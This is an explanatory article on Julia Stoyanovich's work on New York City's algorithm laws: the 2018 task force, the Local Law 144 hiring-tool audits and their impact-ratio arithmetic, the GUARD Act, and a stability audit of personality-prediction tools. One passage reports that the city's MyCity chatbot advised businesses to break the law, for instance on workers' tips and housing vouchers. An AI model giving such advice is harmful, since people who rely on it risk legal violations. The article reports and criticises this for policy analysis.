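# Julia Stoyanovich and NYU's Center for Responsible AI in New York City's algorithm laws

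## Stoyanovich, her center and the two city laws

Julia Stoyanovich is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who has worked since the late 2010s on how New York City should govern software that makes decisions about people. She sat on the task force that the city convened in 2018 to study its agencies' algorithms. In 2020 she backed a bill on hiring software, which the City Council passed in 2021 as Local Law 144. She later criticized how the city carried it out.

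Stoyanovich's field is data management, the branch of computer science that deals with collecting, storing, combining and querying data. Her 2009 doctoral dissertation at Columbia was about search and ranking. Much hiring software does something similar, ranking a long list of people for a recruiter who starts reading at the top. She now studies how to build fairness, transparency and data protection into each stage of handling data. According to *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*, a profile by her engineering school, NYU Tandon, she argued in a February 2026 talk at the United Nations that responsible AI begins with the data that models use.

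At NYU she directs the Center for Responsible AI (R/AI), which she founded with her colleague Steven Kuyan. The center does research and teaches the public. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) described sessions the center was running that autumn with the Queens Public Library. Staff explained hiring algorithms to job seekers, told them about the bill then before the Council and asked what they thought of it.

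In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), Stoyanovich argued that software vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the debate over the hiring law. The submission also encloses her two 2022 statements, and in one she presents herself as "an individual with no commercial interests in AEDT development, use, or auditing" (AEDT is the law's abbreviation for a hiring tool). The disclaimer covers only commercial interests. Her center has a public AI course of the kind she urges the city to pay for, and it offered to convene job seekers for the city's rule-making. She disclosed both facts in the same testimony, and neither gives her a stake in whether a particular product does well in an audit.

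### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that uses data to make, or help make, decisions about people. It may or may not involve AI. In her 2020 testimony to the Council, Stoyanovich said that such systems process data about people, some of it sensitive or proprietary, and help make decisions that matter to their lives and livelihoods. She added that people and software make the decisions together, and that the designers' stated goal is to improve efficiency while promoting, or at least not hindering, equitable access to opportunity.

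School admissions are an example from government. The city's Department of Education assigns every child a lottery number for school places, which parents receive as a string of unreadable code. Stoyanovich complained about this at a hearing of the Commission on Government Efficiency (2026), which reviews the City Charter.

As an example from hiring, she has used a résumé screener built by Amazon. Its stated aim was to make the company's workforce more diverse, but a designer's goal is not evidence of what a system does. Press reports in 2018 revealed that the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". She says the likely cause was bias in the past hiring decisions used to train it.

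### Local Law 49 and the task force

Local Law 49 of 2018 covered only systems that city agencies use. The bill as introduced would have made agencies publish their source code, according to Greyerbiehl's *Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2020), a paper from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York advocacy group. After Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration raised concerns about its contracts with software vendors, the Council dropped the requirement and created a task force instead. De Blasio convened it in May 2018, with 17 members and three co-chairs. All three co-chairs were city officials, and six members came from agencies such as the police and education departments. The other eleven, including Stoyanovich, came from universities, advocacy groups and the technology industry.

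The law set the group six questions, which the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reprinted in its final report:

- which agency systems should come under its recommended procedures;
- how a person affected by a decision could request and get an explanation;
- how the city could find out whether a system falls disproportionately on people of a given age, race, gender, disability or other protected status;
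- what the city should do for people harmed by such a system;
- what information the public needs in order to assess how each system works;
- whether the city could feasibly archive its systems and their data.

The law expressly exempted the city from any duty to follow the recommendations or disclose proprietary information. Members had trouble even finding out which systems the agencies ran.

The definition's breadth also caused trouble. Local Law 49 covered any "computerized implementations of algorithms" that make decisions or assist in making them, and the task force noted in its report that city employees use databases and Microsoft Excel every day. The Council avoided this problem in the hiring law by explicitly excluding spreadsheets, calculators, databases and junk-mail filters, as long as they do not support decisions or materially affect people.

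### From Int 1894 to Local Law 144

The task force's remit did not cover private companies. In 2020, the Council addressed them in a bill, Int 1894, titled "Sale of automated employment decision tools". The bill made the companies that sold the tools responsible for auditing them.

Stoyanovich strongly supported the bill but warned that the audits and disclosures could become a rubber stamp without much more work. Others wanted the bill rewritten. In a joint letter published as S.T.O.P.'s *RE* (2020), civil rights and labor groups asked the Council to require both employers and vendors to measure and remedy disparate impact, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn (2020) argued on S.T.O.P.'s behalf for a far broader definition of the tools. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed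 out that the vendors' customers are employers, not workers, and that several prominent vendors offered to cover their customers' legal costs.

The Council passed an amended bill on November 10, 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *A Local Law To amend the administrative code* (2021) makes it unlawful for an employer or employment agency to *use* an unaudited tool, but puts no duty on the seller. The change places responsibility on the party that makes the hiring decision and deals with the applicant. That party often knows least about how the software works and may not have enough data to test it, so vendors remain involved in practice. In an example from the city regulator's rules, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor the records it has collected from several employers.

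### What the hiring law requires

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the law's detailed rules and enforces them. The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). An AEDT is software built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion in the city.

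Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends largely on the word "substantially". Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human's. A tool that produces résumé scores therefore falls outside the law if the employer gives the score and an interview equal weight and lets neither override the other. At the department's hearing in January 2023, seven of the ten people who commented called this reading too narrow, according to HR Brew's *NYC's bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges*. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, objected that humans always play some part in hiring. The department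 widened its definition of machine learning in response to comments, but kept the three-part test in the final rules.

The law also protects only employees up for promotion and people who have already applied for a specific position, so it doesn't cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement. Yet one of Stoyanovich's own examples in 2020 involved advertising. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had created simulated web users who differed only in stated gender, and Google showed an advertisement for executive career coaching 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

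An employer whose tool is covered has these duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for, or hold a financial interest in, its vendor or the employer. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor: Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, class the arrangement as an external audit, in which the organization under examination hires the examiner.
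- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool, and leave it there for at least six months after the last use. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each.
- **Notice.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the jobs section of its website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although DCWP's rules add that the employer need not provide one.

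The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for thirty days could cost up to $44,000, before any fines for missing notices. The law was to take effect on January 1, 2023. DCWP postponed that to April 15 while it redrafted the rules, then issued the final version on April 6 and set July 5, 2023 as the start of enforcement, as National Law Review's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* (2023) reported.

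### The arithmetic of the audit

The required test rests on two quantities. For a tool that picks candidates to move forward:

selection rate of a group = candidates in the group who advance ÷ candidates in the group who applied

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 30 of the women advance, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. Men are the most selected group, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the women's is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

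The auditor makes this calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. In January 2023, Stoyanovich complained to DCWP that discrimination based on such combinations, called intersectional discrimination, was out of scope. This was a fair reading of the law, which does not mention it, but DCWP had added combined categories to its draft rules the month before. She also raised age and disability, which remained out of scope.

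Combined categories can reveal gaps that broad ones hide, but the groups are smaller. In DCWP's sample audit of a résumé screener, women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.979, while Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, the lowest of any combined group. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, if the summary includes a reason and the group's size and rate.

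Some tools give each candidate a score but select nobody. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median. In DCWP's example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.82. The method is simple, but it ignores how far above or below the median each person scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if men have the twenty highest scores and the recruiter interviews only twenty people.

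Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios, but neither the law nor its rules set a minimum. In the culture-fit example, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. It might still face a discrimination claim, because the law preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission.

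### Her testimony to the city

Stoyanovich has taken her case to bodies with different powers. The Council can pass and amend laws. DCWP could decide only how Local Law 144 would work. The Commission on Government Efficiency can propose changes to the City Charter, the city's founding document, which then go to the voters. Her first entry below, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019), is a joint statement with Barocas, a fellow task force member from Cornell University and Microsoft Research. In it, they told the Council their concerns about the task force while it was still at work. Her statement on Int 1894 is dated November 12, 2020, one day before the hearing.

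| Body | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| City Council | April 4, 2019 | The task force's lack of information about city systems (with Barocas) |
| City Council | November 12, 2020 | Support for Int 1894, with requests for broader audits, clearer disclosure and public education |
| DCWP | June 6, 2022 | The same three requests, now for the enforcement of Local Law 144 |
| DCWP | November 4, 2022 | A role for job seekers and employees in setting standards for audits and notices |
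| DCWP | January 23, 2023 | Guidance on notices to candidates, and audits of whether tools work |
| Commission on Government Efficiency | June 11, 2026 | Rules for the city's own use of AI, written into the Charter |

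## What the task force was not allowed to see

On April 4, 2019, the City Council's technology committee held a hearing on the progress of the ADS Task Force, whose report was due that November. Two task force members, Stoyanovich and Barocas, submitted a joint statement. Their main complaint was that the city would not tell the task force which automated decision systems its agencies used.

Stoyanovich and Barocas reasoned in three steps:

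1. Nobody can write useful recommendations for governing a set of systems without knowing something about those systems.
2. Task force members had asked for this information many times, and the city had yet to identify a single system.
3. Members would therefore have to work from hypothetical examples, and their report would be too abstract to apply.

The day before the hearing, the city suggested that it might provide two examples, but it gave no date.

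At the same hearing, the task force's chairs confirmed that it had not reviewed any of the city's systems and had not agreed on what counted as one. They also confirmed that the city did not plan to give members or the public a list of the systems. *Confronting Black Boxes*, an account of the process that Richardson (2019) edited for the AI Now Institute, records these admissions.

Someone who has never seen a city algorithm can still sensibly recommend that the city list its algorithms or hire people to oversee them, but more specific advice is harder to give without knowing the systems. For example, Local Law 49 called for recommendations on how a person could get an explanation of a decision. The Department of Education matches children to schools by an explicit procedure, so an official could in principle trace one child's result step by step. An agency that buys a model from a vendor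 may have neither the code nor the data to do the same, so a single rule for both cases would have to be vague.

Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to press the city for information and, if that failed, to amend the law to give task force members the authority to request it. They also asked the Council to allow more time if members needed it, and to oversee the task force more closely, because members could not find out how or why the city was making decisions about their work. They doubted that leaders who shared so little would act on recommendations that were largely about openness.

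The committee's chair, Peter Koo, sent written follow-up questions, which the task force's chair answered in May. But the task force finished on its original schedule, and Local Law 49, as reprinted in the task force's final report, gives members no power to demand records.

### The ADS Cards

Members had already worked on a way for agencies to describe their systems. An "ADS Card" was a form that asked the developers and operators of a system for specific details about it. Stoyanovich and Barocas called the cards a promising effort and attached them to their testimony. They cited three pieces of research behind the idea:

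- *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining why and how its makers collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for.
- *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed something similar for trained models, including their intended uses and how well they perform for different groups of people.
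- *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018), which Stoyanovich co-wrote, described a label that shows which attributes most affect a ranking, whether small changes would reorder it, and how different groups fare in it.

An agency can fill in a form like this without publishing source code or anyone's personal records. If an answer would create a security risk, the agency can withhold it and give the reason. But the agency or its vendor is describing its own system, and readers can't check the answers without further access.

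The city had its Automated Decision Systems Task Force abandon the cards at the start of 2019, for reasons that Stoyanovich and Barocas said were unclear to them. The final report doesn't mention the cards, but it includes a weaker version of the idea. The task force recommended that agencies report on their most important systems, and suggested that the reports "may include" a system's purpose, the types of data it uses, its technical design and the results of any tests.

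### The city's reasons

City officials had worried about disclosure from the beginning. At a Council hearing in October 2017, they warned that publishing source code could expose the city's systems to attack, and that people who understood an algorithm might game it. A later draft of the bill would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use. The Council removed that requirement before passing Local Law 49, which gave the city some grounds for thinking it did not have to give anyone a list. Richardson countered that no official had ever said a list was outside the task force's remit.

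In the "Challenges" chapter of its final report, the task force described a disagreement among its members. Some strongly believed that they needed to review at least some of the city's systems. Others replied that the city first had to work out which tools met the legal definition, and then whether it could lawfully show them to members. The city had duties to protect residents' personal information, public safety, the security of its infrastructure and some proprietary material.

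The law's definition was broad enough to cover everyday spreadsheets, and it was often unclear what counted as a "decision", since an agency's action may follow several decisions. Some members still preferred a broad definition because a narrow one could leave out important tools. Others thought a broad one would distract the city from the systems the law was meant for. After many months, the members gave up on finding a replacement and turned to criteria for ranking systems by priority, such as how complex a tool is, whether it uses personal information, and how much it could affect someone's liberty or finances.

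None of this explains why members had seen no examples after almost eleven months, since some systems can clearly fit a definition even when others are hard to classify. In March 2019 the city comptroller wrote to the task force's chairs asking about eight types of algorithmic system that agencies used. A week after the April hearing, the AI Now Institute published a chart of known systems in the city, compiled from press reports and other public documents.

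The concerns about privacy and security carry more weight. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that the task force had to address them, but objected to their use as "blanket reasons" for silence. They argued that members needed basic details of an actual system, and the specific reason for keeping part of it secret, to weigh openness against privacy. Local Law 49 let the city restrict attendance at meetings that might involve protected information, so its drafters evidently expected such information to come up.

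Two months earlier, in testimony to the Council on February 12, 2019, Stoyanovich had proposed a more technical answer to the privacy problem. She said that transparency about algorithms depends on transparency about data, because the same learning method can make different predictions, and different kinds of mistakes, when trained on different data. She added that developers use data to design and test even systems that do not learn from it, such as the school-matching procedure. By this standard, the list of systems that the task force wanted would have been only a start.

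Stoyanovich did not want the city to publish everything. She cited the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who in 1997 identified the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymized" hospital records by linking them to voter rolls. For sensitive data, Stoyanovich suggested a range of options between open publication and a secure room for approved researchers. One was synthetic data, and her slides show how DataSynthesizer, a tool she helped build, makes it. The tool first summarizes each column of the real data, recording details such as the range of ages and the share of missing entries. It then generates artificial records from that summary and lets the user compare them with the real data.

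An outside researcher could study records like these without seeing a real person's file, but the records reproduce only the patterns in the summary. If the summary treats age and neighborhood separately, the artificial records can't show whether older people in one neighborhood are unusual. A tester can learn how a finished system behaves without having its training data, by feeding in cases and looking at the results, so Stoyanovich went too far in telling the Council that this was impossible. The training data is more useful for finding out why the results are wrong.

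### What the task force produced

The city eventually showed the task force four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, after officials had set up a procedure for legal review. The final report gives no date for this, and doesn't identify the systems or describe what members learned from them. It also thanks twelve agencies and offices, including those four departments, for "insights or informational briefings". The briefings it describes gave useful background on how the city runs administrative hearings, buys goods and services, protects privacy and enforces its human rights law, but they were no substitute for seeing the software.

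Mayor de Blasio released the report on November 19, 2019. Its recommendations have three themes:

- **Capacity.** The city should create a central body to set policy on automated decision systems, advise agencies and decide which systems need attention first. Agencies should get the money and trained staff to manage them.
- **Public discussion.** The city should explain these systems in plain language and consult the communities that they affect.
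- **Formal management.** Agencies should report on their highest-priority systems and publish what the law allows. They should also answer questions from people affected by a decision, and check whether a system falls disproportionately on a protected group.

The task force did not agree on how much detail agencies should have to report or whether the central body should have enforcement powers. Archiving was one of the six subjects Local Law 49 had assigned it. The task force recommended keeping older versions of agencies' published reports, but did not settle which parts of the systems themselves the city could feasibly preserve. Most members agreed that vendors' secrecy claims can keep important information from the public, but they left the matter for later study.

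Much of this is as abstract as Stoyanovich and Barocas had feared. For example, the task force recommended that the central body develop a process for assessing disproportionate impact, but left it to decide which systems to assess, how and when. A shortage of examples was only part of the cause. The task force wrote that it had sometimes reached consensus by choosing a general recommendation over a specific one, and that it wanted its advice to outlast current technology. Some members also feared that too much detail would suggest more certainty than the group had. More time with real systems might have eased that fear, but it wouldn't have settled the argument over enforcement.

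The AI Now Institute published *Confronting Black Boxes* two weeks later as a shadow report, an unofficial counterpart to a government report. Its contributors wrote it before the official version came out, so it harshly criticizes the process but does not assess the final recommendations. Richardson described the public record as insufficient and pointed to "missteps and missed opportunities" that other governments should avoid. For instance, the task force cut short the public comments at its first forum and never announced its summer community meetings on its website. Meredith Whittaker, a task force member who had co-founded AI Now, endorsed the shadow report. Stoyanovich is not among its contributors or endorsers.

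Her view of the official report is less clear. The task force listed her as a contributor, but it presented the recommendations as a consensus and did not attribute positions to individuals, so her name is not evidence that she approved of every part. She later drew on the report's call for public education and continued to complain about the lack of information. "We don't actually know where government entities or businesses use these systems," she said in NYU Tandon's *Why it's so hard to regulate algorithms*, and this made it hard to write more concrete rules.

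### The same demand after 2019

De Blasio acted on the recommendation for a central body by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. His successor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The Council passed a more lasting measure, a law requiring each agency to report every year on the automated decision systems it has used. These reports come close to the list that the task force never received.

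In October 2023 the Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. In remarks quoted in NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*, Stoyanovich said New York had been the first to start, and it pained her that after five or six years the city was "not very far along" and had not set out principles for governing AI. The city later said it had addressed 35 of the 37 goals, though City & State could not establish how many it had completed. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*).

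New York City built the MyCity chatbot to help small business owners, but it misstated local policy and gave them advice that could lead them to break the law, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Adams kept it online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Mayor Says New York City Will 'Iron Out Kinks' in Errant Chatbot* (2024). Stoyanovich called the approach "reckless and irresponsible". She objected that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

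Developers often release software early and correct it in use, but a shopkeeper who trusted a wrong answer from the chatbot could break the law. The case also differs from the one Stoyanovich and Barocas made in 2019, because anyone could question the chatbot and find its mistakes without the city's help. Outsiders can't do that with software an agency uses internally, which the public may not even know exists. The chatbot is therefore better evidence for testing systems before release than for opening them to inspection.

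### The GUARD Act

On November 25, 2025, the New York City Council passed three bills it called the GUARD Act. Int 199 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. Int 926 provides for minimum standards for agencies' use of AI, which the Council said would cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. Int 1024 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

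On paper, the office has a much stronger position than the task force, a temporary group of volunteers whose outside members depended on officials for information. The office is supposed to analyze agencies' tools, assess their risks before deployment, take complaints from the public and carry out "corrective action", according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). It can hardly do these jobs without seeing the systems. But the bill summary includes no power to compel an agency or vendor to hand over records, and no penalty for refusing. If an agency resists, whether the office gets the records may depend largely on what "corrective action" allows.

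Civil liberties groups had raised this kind of concern at a hearing on earlier drafts in October 2024. Maestro (2024), in *Testimony by Dario Maestro*, asked on behalf of S.T.O.P. for real enforcement authority. Schwarz (2024), in *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz*, opposed the drafts for the New York Civil Liberties Union, arguing that they lacked clear requirements and covered too little. When the bills passed, John Paul Farmer, the city's chief technology officer under de Blasio, worried instead about whether reviews would be quick enough for agencies and flexible enough to let them experiment with low-risk tools.

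The public may still see less than the office does. The required list covers systems that the office assessed before deployment, so a tool that an agency was already using might not appear on it. The agencies' yearly reports should fill part of that gap.

City & State's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the city was late in setting up the office. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had inherited a legal duty to create it.

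A month earlier, on June 11, Stoyanovich had asked the Commission on Government Efficiency to put three rules for the city's use of automated systems before voters that November, as additions to the City Charter:

- **Disclose it.** The city must tell people in plain language when it uses an automated system to make a decision about them, what the system decides and how to question it.
- **Prove it works.** No agency may deploy a system for high-stakes decisions, such as those on benefits, housing, hiring or schools, without showing that it works.
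- **Let people contest it.** Anyone affected has a right to a real explanation, an appeal and contact with a human being.

In 2019 she had wanted information for the task force, and now she wanted it for everyone a system affects. She used the chatbot to argue for proof. She said it had cost more than half a million dollars and had told employers they could keep workers' tips and landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. Mamdani's administration had since shut it down to save money.

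She also told the commission that the charter did not contain one word about AI or automated decision systems. This is hard to reconcile with the GUARD Act. Gutiérrez, Hanif and colleagues proposed adding a section on the new office to the charter in *Int. No. 199*, and the title of Int 926, listed in tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025), also describes a charter amendment.

She went to the voters because "nothing else has worked". She had watched one mayor create an algorithms officer and the next abolish the post, so she had good cause to want rules that would outlast an administration. But an administration can also be slow to carry out a binding law, as with the overdue oversight office. Her proposed right of appeal might help, because people outside city government could use it themselves.

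## What a hiring audit should test

An auditor who examines a hiring tool could be looking for any of three things:

- **Group outcomes:** whether candidates of different races, sexes or ages advance at different rates.
- **Job relevance:** whether the features that drive the tool's scores, such as a degree or a manner of speaking, matter for the job.
- **Validity:** whether the tool measures what its maker claims, and whether the candidates it favors turn out to do the job better.

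Local Law 144 requires an audit to check only group outcomes, and only by sex, race and ethnicity. In its December 2022 draft rules, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), DCWP told auditors to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios "at a minimum", and it kept that approach in the final rules. An auditor may test more, but the minimum is enough for an employer to meet the audit requirement.

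### A coin flip does well

In her 2020 testimony, Stoyanovich asked whether a hiring tool could pick out promising candidates "better than a random coin flip". A tool that flipped a coin for each applicant would advance about half of the men, the women, and each racial group. Every selection rate would be about 0.5, so every impact ratio would be about 0.5/0.5 = 1.0, the best possible result.

The tool is still worthless for choosing people. If 200 people apply and 40 of them would do the job well, the coin advances about 100 people, of whom about 20 would do it well, the same one in five as among all applicants. The recruiter has fewer résumés to read, but could have got the same result by discarding half of them at random.

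When a group is small, chance alone can make a fair selection process look biased. DCWP's sample audit includes 17 Native American women. If a fair coin flip decided whether each woman advanced, six or fewer would advance about one time in six. Their impact ratio would then be 0.71 or less compared with a group in which exactly half advanced.

A tool can also be useful and still produce unequal results. Stoyanovich pointed out that average scores on the math section of the SAT, a college admission test, differ between racial groups, a gap that researchers often trace to inequalities early in life. Math ability may matter for a job, but an employer who screens applicants by that score will probably advance the groups at different rates. An auditor who reports only those rates can't say whether the score helps the employer choose people who do the job well.

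She raised the coin flip while discussing software that claims to predict job performance from body language and speech in interview videos. She called such tools "at best an elaborate random number generator".

### What she asked for

Stoyanovich supported checking group outcomes, but wanted audits to cover job relevance and effectiveness too. On relevance, she quoted Jenny Yang, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, who had warned that models can pick up correlations caused by statistical noise or by bias in past data. For instance, if a company's highest-rated engineers happen to live near the office, a model may learn to favor nearby addresses, even though a long commute doesn't make anyone a worse engineer. Where people live is also often correlated with their race. Listing "address" as one of the tool's features wouldn't explain why it should count,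 so Stoyanovich wanted the audit to cover the reason for using it.

To judge whether a tool was effective, she wanted to know what criteria and methods the evaluators had used, and whether they had tested it on people similar to New York's population. A tool that works on one group of applicants may fail on another. She also wanted all audits to follow the same published criteria, so that employers could compare products before buying and the public could debate the standard.

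She repeated these requests to DCWP in 2022, and in January 2023 she pressed the department on effectiveness, age and disability. Age discrimination had been the most prominent subject in readers' comments on a 2021 New York Times article she co-wrote about hiring technology. She had also told the Council that online personality tests reportedly rejected people with depression or bipolar disorder disproportionately, even when they had the right skills.

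Auditors could apply the existing calculation to age if applicants disclosed it. Disability is harder because, as she noted, people often don't report one, and an auditor can't calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who is in it. An auditor would need a different kind of test, such as checking whether an online assessment works for someone using a screen reader.

Her complaint about intersectional discrimination was out of date even before the December 2022 draft, because the examples in the September version already used combined categories, according to JD Supra's *New York City Updates Proposed Rules*. The complaint still holds for combinations that involve age or disability, since auditors don't have to check how a tool treats older women, for example.

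### A test of two personality tools

Stoyanovich and seven co-authors tested two products, Crystal and Humantic AI, that infer a job candidate's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile (Rhea, Markey et al., 2022, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*).

Crystal and Humantic AI both score people on the four DiSC traits of dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five traits, which psychologists have studied much more. Employers can rank candidates by how closely they match an ideal profile. Crystal advertised 80 percent accuracy and Humantic AI 80 to 100 percent, but neither explained how it had measured this. The DiSC website itself advises against using the scores to screen job applicants.

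The researchers tested assumptions that the vendors had built into their own products, not whether personality is measurable or predicts success at work. A candidate's score should not depend on file type. It should be similar whether it comes from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, because both products let employers compare candidates across the two. It should also stay stable over time, because employers compare people scored months apart.

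These all test stability, meaning whether a tool gives the same person the same result when only details irrelevant to the job change. A tool must be stable to be valid, but stability isn't enough, because software that gave everyone the same score would also be stable.

The team recruited 94 NYU graduate students in technical fields, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers fed the products pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in one respect. They compared the scores in three ways:

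- **Rank correlation** shows whether the two versions put candidates in the same order. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The team took its threshold from a standard psychometrics textbook, which treats 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as desirable.
- **A Wilcoxon signed-rank test** shows whether one version tends to produce higher scores than the other.
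- **Total change** adds up how far a person's scores move across all the traits.

The table gives the range of rank correlations across traits.

| What differed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé file format | 0.822 to 0.918 (PDF and plain text) | 0.982 to 0.998 (PDF and Word) |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 (27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn) |
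| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Same résumé, scored again about a month later | Identical | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Crystal's file-format result is the easiest to interpret because the words on the résumé were the same. For two people, the steadiness score was about 30 from plain text and about 60 from a PDF. For two others, the PDF score was half the plain-text score. Humantic AI did much better on file format, but the team compared different formats for it than it did for Crystal, so this doesn't show that Humantic AI would have handled plain text equally well.

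Résumés and LinkedIn profiles contain different text, so some disagreement between their scores is reasonable, but the correlations were far lower than those between file formats. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with the trait it measures can't exceed the square root of its correlation with an equally good second version. For Crystal's dominance score, that maximum is about 0.91 based on the file-format comparison (√0.822) and 0.48 based on the résumé-LinkedIn comparison (√0.233). The disagreement between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is therefore much stronger evidence against validity, even though the file-format result is more striking.

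The results over several months are weaker evidence, since students may have rewritten their profiles in the meantime.

The researchers also found why adding a link mattered so much. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI imported information from that profile and tied the profile to any email address in the document. From then on, it returned the same personality for that email address, even when a document contained nothing else. In one case it linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to a reference's email address.

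Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could be considered a valid instrument. Their finding applies to the versions on sale in 2020 and 2021, which the vendors may have changed since. The sample was small, young and technical, so it would not meet Stoyanovich's own standard of testing on people like New York's population. The team examined personality scores, not the match scores that employers may use for ranking, and did not study whom employers hired. But a vendor can't defend its product just by pointing to the narrow sample, because computer science graduates are plausible users of these tools and their scores should have been stable too.

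Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and so gave up possible access to the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company altered its product in response, but could not rule it out.

The team released software for running the same kind of test on any system that takes an input and returns a score, whether or not the score measures personality. That would include a language model that rates résumés.

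### What the published audits contain

Audits under Local Law 144 often fail to show even whether outcomes differ between groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and November 2024. Two of its six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union.

They compared the results with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. A full audit can report 23 ratios, so most of the ratios could still have been above 0.8. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, examined an earlier and smaller collection of audits, in which 96 percent of the individual ratios were above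 0.8.

The more serious problem was missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if 45 of a group's 100 known applicants advance, and the comparison group has a selection rate of 0.50, the reported ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants gave no race and all belong to the first group, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 45/150 = 0.30 to 95/150 = 0.63, and the true ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

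Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70 percent could be below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

Auditors can use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. Some of these auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios had nothing to do with the hiring tool. Most reports used real records, but auditors could pool them from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how many came from the company that posted the audit.

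In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. An outsider who doesn't know the job can't judge whether a feature is relevant to it.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), and auditors among them described some of the causes. Vendors were reluctant to hand over data, and their nondisclosure agreements with employers were another obstacle. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split. An interviewee said DCWP gave so little guidance on sampling that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

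The interviewees also disagreed about whether an auditor could advise a client on how to fix a tool and still be independent. No body certifies auditors for this work or sets a standard for it.

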